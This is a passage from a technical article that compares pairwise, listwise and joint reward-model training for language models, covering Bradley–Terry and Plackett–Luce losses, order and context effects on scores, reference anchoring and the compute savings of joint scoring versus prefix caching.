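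*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) relies on this cancellation to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It expresses the reward as a term computed from the language model's probabilities plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant would be impractical to calculate, but it drops out of both the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce formulas, so full rankings don't fix the level of the reward either.

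*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nevertheless claims that pairwise models learn only differences in reward, while listwise models "learn absolute reward scale". This is wrong if it refers to the level of the scores, because the Plackett–Luce loss that the guide gives in support has the invariance described above. The guide also notes in its training advice that raw reward-model outputs can have an arbitrary scale and offset.

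"Scale" might instead mean the size of one unit. Listwise losses have no advantage over Bradley–Terry here, because under all three losses a gap of 1 between two answers means that the model puts the odds of preferring the higher-scored one at about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying the scores changes all three losses. In the example, doubling the four scores lowers the cross-entropy from 0.51 to 0.18. The unit also depends on judges sometimes disagreeing. If every judgment fitted one consistent order, training could keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps without limit.

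Developers who want scores with a fixed level need more than comparisons. The guide describes one option in the TRL software library, a penalty that keeps the average reward near zero. The penalty also works with a pairwise loss. With a joint scorer, the arbitrary constant in the scores can differ between sets of candidates for the same prompt, so scores from different sets may not be comparable.

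### Regression on ratings

Ratings can fix the level directly. If people grade each answer, the model can learn to predict the grades $g_i$ by minimising the mean squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - g_i)^2$$

Suppose the four answers have ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The model's scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 are all too low, so the loss is about 4.1 and the gradient is (−1.00, −1.00, −1.25, −0.75). Training would raise all four scores, which no comparison loss could do. Adding 2 to each score would cut the loss to about 0.1. But B and C now have the same target, so regression would pull their scores together even though the judge prefers B.

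In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then choose one and record how strongly they preferred it. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, though, the difference in ratings correlated closely with the strength of the preference (0.90).

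The team then trained pointwise reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, using either the ratings or the preferences. It tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a better and a worse response:

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
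| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the annotators thought the chosen response slightly better, better or much better. It came within 0.3 points of regression, a gap too small to favour either. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of loss matters less than whether it uses all the information in the annotations. Combining the two sources did slightly better than using either alone.

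The two models scored responses on very different scales. The regression model's predictions usually stayed within the 0-to-4 range of its training data, so a 4 still meant a perfectly helpful response. The best Bradley–Terry model, further improved by extrapolating its weights, gave RewardBench responses scores between −33.5 and 2.65. A developer could use the regression model to discard every response below 3, but the Bradley–Terry scores are useful only for ranking responses to the same prompt. The experiment had two responses per prompt, so it compared ratings with pairs but didn't test longer lists.

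### What theory says about keeping the ranking whole

The pairs in a ranking overlap. In the example, answer A appears in three of the six pairs, but the pairwise loss treats those three results as if they were independent. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies the effect of this. It compares two ways of estimating a reward function from rankings of K answers: maximising the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the whole ranking, or splitting the ranking into pairs and maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

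The estimate from whole rankings and the estimate from rankings split into pairs both approach the true reward function as the data grow. Splitting works because, if people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that A ranks above B in a long list equals the Bradley–Terry probability for A and B alone. Each pair is therefore modelled correctly, but treating the pairs as independent wastes some information. Zhu and colleagues prove that the whole-ranking estimate is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data it has a smaller error for the same number of rankings.

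A ranking contains far fewer independent comparisons than pairs. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that, under Plackett–Luce, comparisons are independent if they have no answers in common. A ranking of nine answers has 36 pairs but can provide at most four such comparisons.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that people rank answers as the Plackett–Luce model assumes. Under the model, if a list contains several copies each of answers A and B, pairing each copy of A with a different copy of B gives several independent comparisons, some of which could favour A and others B. A real judge would surely notice the copies and treat them alike. The efficiency proof relies on the Plackett–Luce model, so it is weaker evidence about human rankings than about simulated ones.

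Zhu and colleagues' proof also assumes pointwise rewards, meaning that each answer has one fixed reward, which the model estimates from that answer's features. In a joint scorer, replacing answer C can change the gap between the scores of A and B, so the proof doesn't directly apply. It also doesn't guarantee a benefit at the size of a real dataset. Even for pointwise rewards, Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into pairs could take less computation and be more accurate in experiments, although their theory showed that longer rankings could make learning more efficient. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) describes that work as part of the motivation for its own test.

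### Best-only labels against rankings in a joint scorer

Yang and colleagues compared best-of-list cross-entropy with Plackett–Luce in their joint model, with the same backbone, training subset and six benchmarks as in their other design tests:

| Benchmark | Task | Cross-entropy | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | Image pairs | 62.1% | 55.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Image pairs | 73.8% | 72.3% |
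| MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | Image pairs | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| MR²Bench-Image | Best of four, images | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| VideoRewardBench | Video pairs | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| MR²Bench-Video | Best of four, videos | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| **Average** | | **64.8%** | **63.8%** |

Yang and colleagues suggest, based on the averages, that learning to identify the best response is more effective than modelling the full ranking. The results on individual benchmarks give this little support. The entire difference comes from VL-RewardBench, without which cross-entropy averages 65.3% and Plackett–Luce 65.4%. Plackett–Luce also scores higher on both video benchmarks.

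If the explanation were right, cross-entropy should do best where the task is to pick the best of four responses. But it leads by only two of 240 questions on MR²Bench-Image and trails by one of 495 on MR²Bench-Video. The large gap is on a benchmark of pairs, where each pair has only one losing response, so there is no order among losers to learn or ignore.

The two losses are also identical for training samples with two responses, which make up about 65% of the full dataset. Only longer lists can produce a difference, and Plackett–Luce gives them more weight. When a model's scores are all still equal, the absolute gradients for a list of seven responses sum to 1.7 times those for a pair under cross-entropy and 4.6 times under Plackett–Luce. Unless Yang and colleagues corrected for length, Plackett–Luce shifted training towards datasets with long lists, such as the text-only Nectar. This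 shift could help on some benchmarks and hurt on others, whether or not the full rankings are useful in themselves.

### Rankings against pairs in robot training

The experiment by Katkuri and colleagues isolates the effect of the loss more cleanly. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. As it practised, a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked sets of three, four or five camera images by how close the robot looked to completing the task. Katkuri and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model that scored each image separately, and used that model's scores to train the robot.

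For each list length, Katkuri and colleagues trained one set of reward models with Plackett–Luce and another with Bradley–Terry on all the pairs in each ranking. Both sets used the same number of queries and the same image sampling method. They also trained reward models on single pairs, where the vision-language model compared only two images at a time. After a warm-up period, every method made four queries in each of 182 rounds. They ran each configuration with five random seeds and tested the final robot policies on 20 attempts per seed.

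| Labels and loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three images, Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Three images, all pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Four images, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Four images, all pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Five images, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Five images, all pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Two images, Bradley–Terry | 89% | 39% | 38% |

Splitting into pairs had a higher success rate than Plackett–Luce in six of the nine matched comparisons and a lower rate in the other three. It averaged 54% over all nine, compared with 52% for Plackett–Luce. Results varied so much between seeds that standard errors reached 22 percentage points.

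Katkuri and colleagues treat the button task with five images, where Plackett–Luce led 26% to 7%, as evidence that keeping the ranking whole can help. A paired test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for the nine comparisons. None of the other eight differences was significant even before correction. They also emphasise that, for every task, at least one list length made Plackett–Luce competitive. That standard is fairly easy to meet when the best of three lengths is chosen after seeing the results.

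Perhaps more surprisingly, the single-pair models averaged 55% across the tasks, about the same as the models trained on rankings, even though four queries with two images provide only four pairwise comparisons and four queries with five images provide 40. The results show no sign of a large benefit from the extra comparisons, but with five seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

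When the team made only one query per round, using three images on the drawer task, success fell to 49% with Plackett–Luce (0% to 85% across seeds) and 55% with all pairs (0% to 100%). Cutting the number of labels clearly made training less reliable, but the results vary too much between seeds to show which loss is better.

An earlier robot-learning paper, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), built ranked lists of recorded movements and also compared the two losses. Its listwise version applied Plackett–Luce to ten movements at a time. The paper reports that the pairwise loss was more stable and did better on most tasks. With 500 preference labels, the average success rate over eight tasks was 75% for the pairwise loss and 67% for Plackett–Luce. Nearly all of that gap came from one task, where the rates were 79% and 18%, and both losses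 averaged 74% on the other seven.

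## What a score means when it depends on the other candidates

The training losses have the same formulas for both designs, but the scores don't mean the same thing. A pointwise score is $r(x, y_i)$, while a joint score has further inputs:

$$r_i = r(x,\ y_i;\ \text{other candidates},\ \text{order})$$

When a model scores candidates jointly, "Answer A scored 1.0" is incomplete without the list of other candidates, because the same answer to the same prompt might score 0.1 in another list. A pointwise score doesn't need that context, since the model scores each answer alone.

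### How a third answer can reverse two others

Luce's choice axiom, published in 1959, gives every option a fixed positive strength. The probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. The axiom's best-known consequence is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*).

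A softmax over pointwise scores has this property. The strength of an answer is $e^r$, so for any list that contains A and B,

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_B}} = e^{r_A - r_B}$$

The other candidates appear only in the denominators of the probabilities for A and B, and these denominators cancel in the ratio of the two. They also cancel in a joint scorer, but adding a third answer to the list can change $r_A$ and $r_B$ themselves.

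Suppose a prompt asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. The right answer is $50. There are three candidates:

- A: "It was $48. To undo a 20% discount, add 20% of $40, which is $8."
- B: "$50."
- C: "It was $50, because 20% of $50 is $10, which leaves $40."

Answer A is wrong but gives a plausible explanation, while B is right and gives none. Two imaginary reward models might score them like this:

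| | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, A and B only | 1.0 | 0.5 | | 1.65 to 1 |
| Pointwise, with C added | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.65 to 1 |
| Joint, A and B only | 1.0 | 0.5 | | 1.65 to 1 |
| Joint, with C listed first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.45 to 1 |

After C is added, the pointwise model still gives a 62% chance that a judge prefers A to B. The joint model's estimate falls from 62% to 31%, so it now ranks B above A.

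*DeepHalo* (2026), a paper on neural models of choice, represents such effects by splitting an option's value into a part for the option itself, a part for each other option present, a part for each pair of other options, and so on. With four candidates, each score has eight parts. In a pointwise model, all but the first are zero. In the example, adding C lowers A's score by 0.9 and raises B's by 0.4. The split treats the options as an unordered set, so a joint scorer with causal attention would need more terms to account for order.

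Whether the reversal is a fault depends on what the scores represent. A reward model estimates how good an answer is, and its estimate can be wrong, so a good reward model should use the evidence in C that A is wrong. If the scores expressed fixed tastes instead, C should be irrelevant, just as someone who prefers tea to coffee has no reason to switch when the café adds cocoa. The problem is that the correction lasts only while C is in the list. When C is removed, A's score returns to 1.0, although its arithmetic is no better than before.

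Pointwise scores satisfy IIA only once training is over, because the choice of answers in the training comparisons can affect which one scores highest. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer B to answer R, 90% prefer R to a third answer G, and 55% prefer B to G. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on comparisons of B and R scores B higher. If it is trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons, it scores R higher, because R wins 65% of its comparisons overall and B wins 57.5%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated a reversal of this kind with synthetic preferences. With two options in the data, training favoured the one the majority preferred. When a third was added, training put almost all the probability on the other of the original two.

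### The case for letting rivals count

Yang, Cheng and colleagues make the most developed argument for scores that depend on the group. Their model, GRRM, writes out a comparison of translations before scoring them. In their "75% off" example, a good translation made a bad one easier to spot. In another example, the source sentence calls Garland the chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and one of two Chinese translations leaves out "Circuit". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both translations 10 out of 10 when it scored them separately, but when it scored them together, it gave the incomplete one a 6 and the complete one a 10. The incomplete translation reads fine on its own, so the missing word is noticeable only next to a version that includes it.

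Yang, Cheng and colleagues also argue that a judge that sees the whole group can adjust how finely it grades, attending to style when the candidates are close and to serious errors when they aren't. In one example, three translations of a headline say that Afghan democracy depends on women's political "status", "role" or "clout". All three scored 10 when judged separately, but they scored 10, 9 and 8 when judged together. The researchers accept that the scores then have no global scale. A gap of two points may reflect a slightly informal word in one list and a factual error in another.

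In these tests, the models often gave translations the maximum score when scoring them separately. Across seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to 28–64% of translations when scoring them separately and 22–40% when scoring them in groups. For DeepSeek-R1, the range was 19–47% separately and 3–13% in groups.

Fewer perfect scores don't necessarily mean better judgments. A model that has to rank its candidates will give them different scores even when they are equally good, and it's debatable whether "role" should have lost a point. These are also generative judges, which mostly write whole numbers on a short scale. A score head outputs a real number with no upper limit, so two different answers almost never tie, and the argument about perfect scores doesn't apply to it. The argument about exposing errors might still apply if the attention layers learn to compare one answer's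 claims with another's.

### How a rival can mislead

The mechanism that helps in the shirt example can also do harm. If C were instead "It was $48, since 20% of $40 is $8," two candidates would agree on the wrong price. A network that had learned to treat agreement as a sign of correctness would then raise A's score and lower B's. In best-of-N selection and GRPO, the candidates usually come from one language model, so they often make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer.

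A weak rival can matter too. Psychologists have found that an option becomes more attractive next to one that is clearly worse in every respect, which they call the decoy effect. *DeepHalo* represents this as a positive contribution from the inferior option to the better one. If a joint scorer learned this effect, adding a poor imitation of an answer to the list could raise that answer's score relative to a strong rival's.

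An answer might assert that all other approaches to the problem are mistaken. In a pointwise model, that sentence can affect only the answer's own score, but in a joint pass it is part of the context for every candidate listed after it. An answer can therefore improve its rank by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own.

When a list contains duplicates, IIA looks like the less sensible rule. Suppose A and B each win half the time, and someone adds an exact copy of B. Under Luce's axiom, each of the three then wins a third of the time, so A's share falls even though the copy adds nothing new. In a model that Rajput and colleagues call elimination by aspects, the copy takes its share only from B, so A still wins half the time. Near-copies are common among samples from one language model, so a softmax over pointwise scores may fit such lists badly.

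### Measurements of added options

Rajput and colleagues ran the most direct test of IIA in a model that returns a probability for each option. They tested Jev, a commercial decision model that classifies text but does not generate it. They gave it messages to sort by topic or by what a customer wanted, first with only the correct label and its strongest rival as options, then with a third label added. They planned the analysis in advance, tried the options in different orders and repeated the calls to measure random variation.

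Every kind of added label shifted the odds between the original two. For messages where the model gave the original two similar probabilities, the typical shift in log-odds on the two main tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.52, compared with variation of about 0.15 to 0.17 between repeated runs of the same comparison. A shift of 0.20 multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2, and a shift of 0.52 by 1.7. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 or more.

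As one might expect, an added label similar to the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer. When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's probability fell from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 49%. There was no sign of a decoy effect. Adding one label hardly changed accuracy, which was 85.5% before and between 85.3% and 86.1% after.

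Rajput and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. The ratios between the answers then stayed almost constant regardless of the other labels in the set, but picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than giving the model the whole list. This is evidence that comparing candidates can improve accuracy enough to justify the instability, at least for a model designed to choose from lists.

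Adding as many as 128 unrelated questions to a call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001, so putting items in one call did not by itself make them interact.

Jev resembles a score head more than a generative judge does, but its options are short labels. No one has yet measured how much adding a full-length answer would shift the scores of two others in a joint reward model.

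People don't follow Luce's axiom reliably either. In Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, and the site fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against common opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%.

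A plausible explanation is that a judge makes partly the same error about two similar answers, and the shared part cancels when the judge compares them. No set of pointwise scores can fit such votes exactly, because a given score gap must predict the same split of votes whether the two answers are similar or not. A joint scorer could learn to widen the gap between near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues offer the extension to reward models only as a hypothesis, because the Arena scores whole models across many prompts.

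They also gave language-model judges three answers at a time. When they pooled the choices over all prompts, a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer, shifting the log-odds between it and the third model's answer by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within single prompts, the shift was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.

Pooling results across prompts can create this pattern without any dependence on the list. Suppose two twin models nearly always beat a third on coding prompts and nearly always lose to it on the rest, with half the prompts of each kind. When only one twin competes, it and the third model each win about half the prompts. When both compete, they split the coding wins, so the third model leads each of them by about two to one, even though the odds within each prompt haven't changed. A fair test of IIA in a reward model therefore has to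 keep the prompt fixed.

### Order as part of the score

With causal attention, a candidate's score can depend on the candidates before it but not on those after it. Across the 24 possible orders of four candidates, each candidate can therefore get up to 16 different scores, one for every possible sequence of predecessors. With eight candidates, each can get up to 13,700.

Shuffling the responses in training, as Yang and colleagues did, does not train the network to keep an answer's score constant across orders. Subtracting the first candidate's score from every score in the list leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so every comparison loss stays the same in every order. A capable network could do this subtraction itself, because all the later hidden states can use information from the first candidate. It would then give zero to whichever answer came first, good or bad, with no increase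 in training loss.

Real training probably doesn't end up exactly there, but the argument is still a reason not to run a joint model on one candidate at a time and treat the results as pointwise scores. The loss on a list of one is always zero, so joint training never directly teaches the network to produce informative scores for a single candidate.

A researcher could easily measure the effect of order by running each benchmark list in several orders and counting how often the winner changed. Yang and colleagues report no such test for their model.

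The standard remedy is to average. Running every order and taking each candidate's mean score gives a result that doesn't depend on order at all, but it takes 24 passes for four candidates and 40,320 for eight. There are cheaper schemes, with gaps:

| Scheme for N candidates | Passes | What remains uneven |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | N! | Nothing |
| Rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) | N | A precedes B in three of the four lists |
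| One order and its reverse | 2 | A takes the end positions, B the middle ones |
| K random orders | K | Chance differences that shrink as K grows |

Scoring the candidates in one order and then in reverse may reduce order effects the most for the compute used, since every pair then appears both ways round. If the scores are instead averaged over K random orders, the standard error falls in proportion to 1/√K. For a candidate whose score has a standard deviation of 0.4 across orders, averaging four orders gives a standard error of 0.2, and reaching 0.1 takes 16. Each extra order requires another forward pass, so these schemes lose some or all of the compute saved by scoring the candidates together. A symmetric attention mask would avoid the repeated passes, but it requires a different network.

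Averaging over positions also doesn't remove the dependence on which candidates are present. In the Jev experiment, a label resembling the wrong answer shifted the log-odds by 0.18 when it came first and by 0.10 when it came last, so averaging would leave a shift between those two values.

### Position and consistency in generative judges

Most measurements of order effects come from models that write their verdicts as text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four families of open-weight models. Swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases.

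That figure is worse than it may look. If a judge prefers A with probability $p$ whatever the order, and its errors are independent, its verdicts in the two orders disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%, the rate for coin tosses. A higher rate means that, on at least some pairs, the judge favours a position strongly enough to prefer A in one order and B in the other.

Pairwise judges can also contradict themselves, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had language models compare all six pairs in sets of four answers from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.2 produced such cycles in 5.0% of sets, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%, the highest, though elsewhere the paper gives the highest rate as 6.7%. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 62.5% of sets, so these judges were mostly consistent. The paper attributes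 the cycles mainly to random error. In line with this, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally more inconsistent when the compared models were closer in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was more inconsistent throughout.

A joint pass with a score head can't produce a cycle within a list, because four scores can always be sorted. Cycles can still occur across lists, where they are harder to notice. For example, A might outscore B in one list, B might outscore C in another, and C might outscore A in a third.

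Giving a generative judge all the candidates at once has mixed results. Yang and colleagues had 13 models choose the best of four answers about images, either directly or by comparing all six pairs and counting wins. Choosing directly raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 6.7 points, but it lowered InternVL3-78B's by 12.9 and R1-Reward's by 18.8, from 58.8% to 40.0%. The other ten models' accuracy changed by less than five points, which could easily be chance with 240 questions. R1-Reward's drop may be due to a lack of training on prompts with four answers.

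None of these rates applies directly to a score head. A generative judge names a winner by its label or position, so a tendency to write "A" rather than "B" is enough to bias it. A score head produces a number at the end of each answer without writing a label. Causal attention gives it a different asymmetry, which could be larger or smaller.

### The best of four bad answers

Comparison losses leave an arbitrary constant in the scores, and in a joint model that constant can change with every list. The model can therefore pick the best of four bad answers and give it a high score. Yang, Cheng and colleagues concede that GRRM has this problem and may not penalise a poor group as a whole, as an absolute metric would. Its reinforcement-learning stage rewarded correct order and correct gaps between scores, neither of which changes if every score rises by one. Any ability to judge absolute quality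 must therefore come mostly from its earlier training to imitate Gemini's scores. For about half of its training groups, the candidate pool also included human reference translations to ensure that some candidates were good, but a group made up entirely of a weak model's output has no such guarantee.

Several common uses of a reward model depend on absolute quality, so they don't work with scores that are relative to the other candidates. A system can't use a fixed threshold to discard bad answers, or to decide that all the candidates are poor and it should sample again. A developer can't sort prompts by score to find the ones a language model handles worst, because equal scores on two prompts may only mean that each answer was better than the other candidates for its prompt by a similar margin.

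Average listwise scores are also unreliable for monitoring a language model over time. If the scores in each list tend to centre on zero, the average will stay near zero even as the model gets better or worse, because all the candidates improve or decline together. A rising average can be just as uninformative. The reward curve from a training run is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### A reference answer in every list

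One remedy is to include a fixed reference answer for each prompt and report how far each candidate is above or below it. Subtracting the reference's score removes the list's arbitrary constant, and the difference has a meaning that a developer can use:

$$P(y_i \succ y_{\text{ref}}) = \sigma(r_i - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose four candidates score 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1, and the reference in the same list scores 2.9. The first candidate scores well above the other three, but its predicted chance of beating the reference is only 29%. A system with a threshold of 50% would reject all four.

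With causal attention, the reference should come first, so that its score doesn't depend on the candidates and every candidate has it as context. The candidates can still affect one another, so a candidate's margin over the reference may depend on which other candidates are in the list. Scoring each candidate in its own two-item list, after the reference, would remove that effect, but it would take N passes and give up any comparison among the candidates.

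Yang, Cheng and colleagues relied on something similar when they evaluated their finished translation systems. A language model scored each translation separately, with a human translation in the prompt as a reference. They likened this to a group of two in which the reference acts as a strong anchor, and they argue that it stabilises the judgment. They also argue that separate scores are reliable enough when averaged over a whole system, even if they rank similar translations poorly. They didn't test the same judge without the reference, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

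The meaning of an anchored score also depends on the reference. If one prompt has an expert's answer and another a mediocre one, the same margin represents different levels of quality, so comparisons across prompts need references of similar quality. Tracking a model over time requires the same prompts, references and reward model. When every candidate is far below the reference, the loss barely penalizes errors in the exact margins, since the candidates' probabilities are all close to zero.

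Developers could instead use a pointwise model trained on ratings to decide which answers are acceptable, then a joint model to rank the ones that pass. Yang, Cheng and colleagues suggest adding absolute quality constraints to relative ranking as future work. But the pointwise filter would still let through answers that look right only when seen alone, which is the weakness that motivated joint scoring. The joint model could then catch such an answer only if the list also contained a better one.

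## What one pass saves in computation

Yang and colleagues claim that their joint model can score N responses up to N times faster than a model that runs once per response. For long videos, the speedup they measured is close to N. But the saving comes from processing the prompt only once, and software can do that for pointwise scoring too.

### Counting tokens

Attention aside, a network's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens it processes. Let $P$ be the length of the prompt, including any image or video, and $R$ the length of each response. Separate passes repeat the prompt every time, so they process $N(P+R)$ tokens. A joint pass processes $P+NR$, plus a few separators. The saving is the ratio of the two:

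$$\frac{N(P+R)}{P+NR}$$

If the prompt is much longer than the responses, this ratio is close to N. If N grows while the lengths stay the same, it levels off at $1+P/R$. With four responses, the saving varies a lot between typical kinds of input:

| Input | Prompt tokens | Tokens per response | Four separate passes | One joint pass | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 12,000 | 200 | 48,800 | 12,800 | 3.8 times |
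| Image | 2,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 times |
| Short text | 100 | 500 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 1.14 times |

With the short text prompt, even a hundred responses would save less than a factor of 1.2.

These lengths are invented, but real tasks cover much the same range. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixFlow*, collected median lengths for several tasks used in reinforcement learning. The last column below applies the formula to the prompt's share of each sequence:

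| Task | Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Prompt's share | Saving at N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about videos | 800–4,900 | 90–140 | 86–98% | 2.8–3.8 times |
| Questions about retrieved documents | 900–2,500 | 200–400 | 80–88% | 2.5–2.9 times |
| Questions about charts and diagrams | 350–640 | 130 | 76–83% | 2.3–2.7 times |
| Software-engineering agents | 1,700 | 12,800 | 13% | 1.1 times |
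| Mathematics and code | 100–900 | 5,000–12,000 | 2–8% | 1.02–1.06 times |

A reward model for videos or long documents can save a lot of computation by processing the prompt once for all the candidates. In mathematics, for which GRPO was invented, the worked answers are so long that repeating the prompt adds almost nothing to the computation.

### What attention adds

Attention compares pairs of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence's length. Under causal attention, a sequence of $L$ tokens has about $L^2/2$ pairs. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and $N$ responses of $R$ tokens each, separate passes have about $N(P+R)^2/2$ pairs in total, and a joint pass has about $(P+NR)^2/2$.

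In the short text case, the separate passes have 0.7 million pairs and the joint pass has 2.2 million, about three times as many. The joint pass has 36% fewer pairs than the separate passes in the image case and 72% fewer in the video case.

The tripling has a limited effect on total computation when sequences are short, because attention between pairs is then a small part of the work. A network with 4 billion parameters, 36 layers and an attention width of 4,096 performs roughly 8 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token outside the pairwise part of attention, and about 0.6 million per pair. For the short text prompt, the separate passes take about 19.6 trillion FLOPs, which is 1.08 times the 18.1 trillion for the joint pass.

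When answers are long, the joint pass needs more computation than separate passes. Suppose a mathematics prompt has 500 tokens and each of four answers has 8,000. The joint pass processes 4% fewer tokens than the separate passes, but in the same network it needs about 60% more FLOPs, because every token in the fourth answer also attends to the first three answers.

### Measurements on one GPU

Yang and colleagues timed their Molmo2-4B models on one NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU. On benchmarks with two responses per prompt, joint scoring cut latency (the time to score one sample) by a factor of about 1.9 and FLOPs by about 1.8. With four responses, it cut latency by a factor of 3.9 and FLOPs by 4.0 on video, and by about 2.0 and 2.3 on images. By the token formula, the 2.3-fold reduction in FLOPs on images corresponds to prompts about three times as long as each response.

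The team varied the number of responses from 2 to 16 on 30 videos. Average latency stayed nearly constant for joint scoring and grew in proportion to N for separate scoring. Token counts from the formula follow the same pattern. In the video case above, going from 2 to 16 responses raises the joint pass from 12,400 tokens to 15,200, and the separate passes from 24,400 to 195,200. Yang and colleagues describe the gain as linear in N, which is nearly true over this range. The formula gives a 12.8-fold saving at N = 16 in this case, and the saving would stay below 61-fold however many responses were added.

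With the team's other backbone, Qwen3-VL-4B, images take more computation than videos, the reverse of the pattern with Molmo2. This is because Qwen3-VL allows up to 16,384 tokens for an image, depending on its resolution, but caps each video frame at 768. On these benchmarks, its input averaged 4,896 tokens for images and 2,180 for videos, while Molmo2's averaged 2,636 for images and 12,539 for videos. A developer therefore can't predict the saving from the type of media alone and has to count the tokens that a particular model produces.

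### Caching the prompt

Scoring each response separately doesn't require processing the prompt again each time. The prompt's hidden states are the same whatever follows. *Hydragen* (2024), a paper on faster text generation, points out that this is also true of the prompt's keys and values, the vectors that later tokens use to draw information from it. Inference software can compute the keys and values once, keep them in memory and reuse them for each response. This is called prefix caching, and widely used inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang support it.

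*Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that batching the responses as separate sequences still means recomputing the prompt for each one, unless the software explicitly shares it. *RKSC* (2026), a paper on speeding up multi-step reasoning, compares its method mainly with a baseline that uses prefix caching, on the grounds that production systems already have prefix caching.

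Yang and colleagues instead describe their baseline as N separate passes and don't mention caching. The baseline can't have used caching, at least for video, because the fourfold reduction in FLOPs they report is possible only if it processed the whole video four times.

How much of the advantage would be left against a cached baseline? Separate scoring with a cache processes the prompt once and each response once, which is $P+NR$ tokens, exactly as many as a joint pass. The 3.8-fold saving on video falls to 1.0, and so do the other two. Attention then favours separate scoring slightly, because the cached responses attend only to the prompt and themselves. The joint pass has this many extra pairs:

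$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}R^2$$

The network uses these pairs to compare the responses. In the 4-billion-parameter example, they add almost nothing to the total FLOPs for the video prompt, about 2% for the image prompt, about 5% for the short text prompt and about 66% for the four long mathematics answers.

| Input, N = 4 | Saving over uncached passes (tokens) | Saving over cached passes (tokens) | Total FLOPs compared with cached passes |
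|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 3.8 times | 1.0 | About the same |
| Image | 2.5 times | 1.0 | 2% more |
| Short text | 1.14 times | 1.0 | 5% more |
| Long mathematics answers | 1.05 times | 1.0 | 66% more |

*From Generation to Scoring* (2026), a LinkedIn paper on labelling members' profiles, notes that even with caching, the engine has to schedule N requests and collect N outputs. It can reuse a prompt only if each request reaches a machine that still has that prompt in its cache. A single joint request avoids both problems, so it might still have slightly lower latency, but we can't tell how much lower from Yang and colleagues' measurements.

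### One pass with separate scores

Pointwise scoring can also offer the convenience of a single request. The mask described earlier, which blocks attention between candidates and restarts the position numbers for each, gives pointwise scores in one pass. Engineers already use it in production and call it multi-item scoring.

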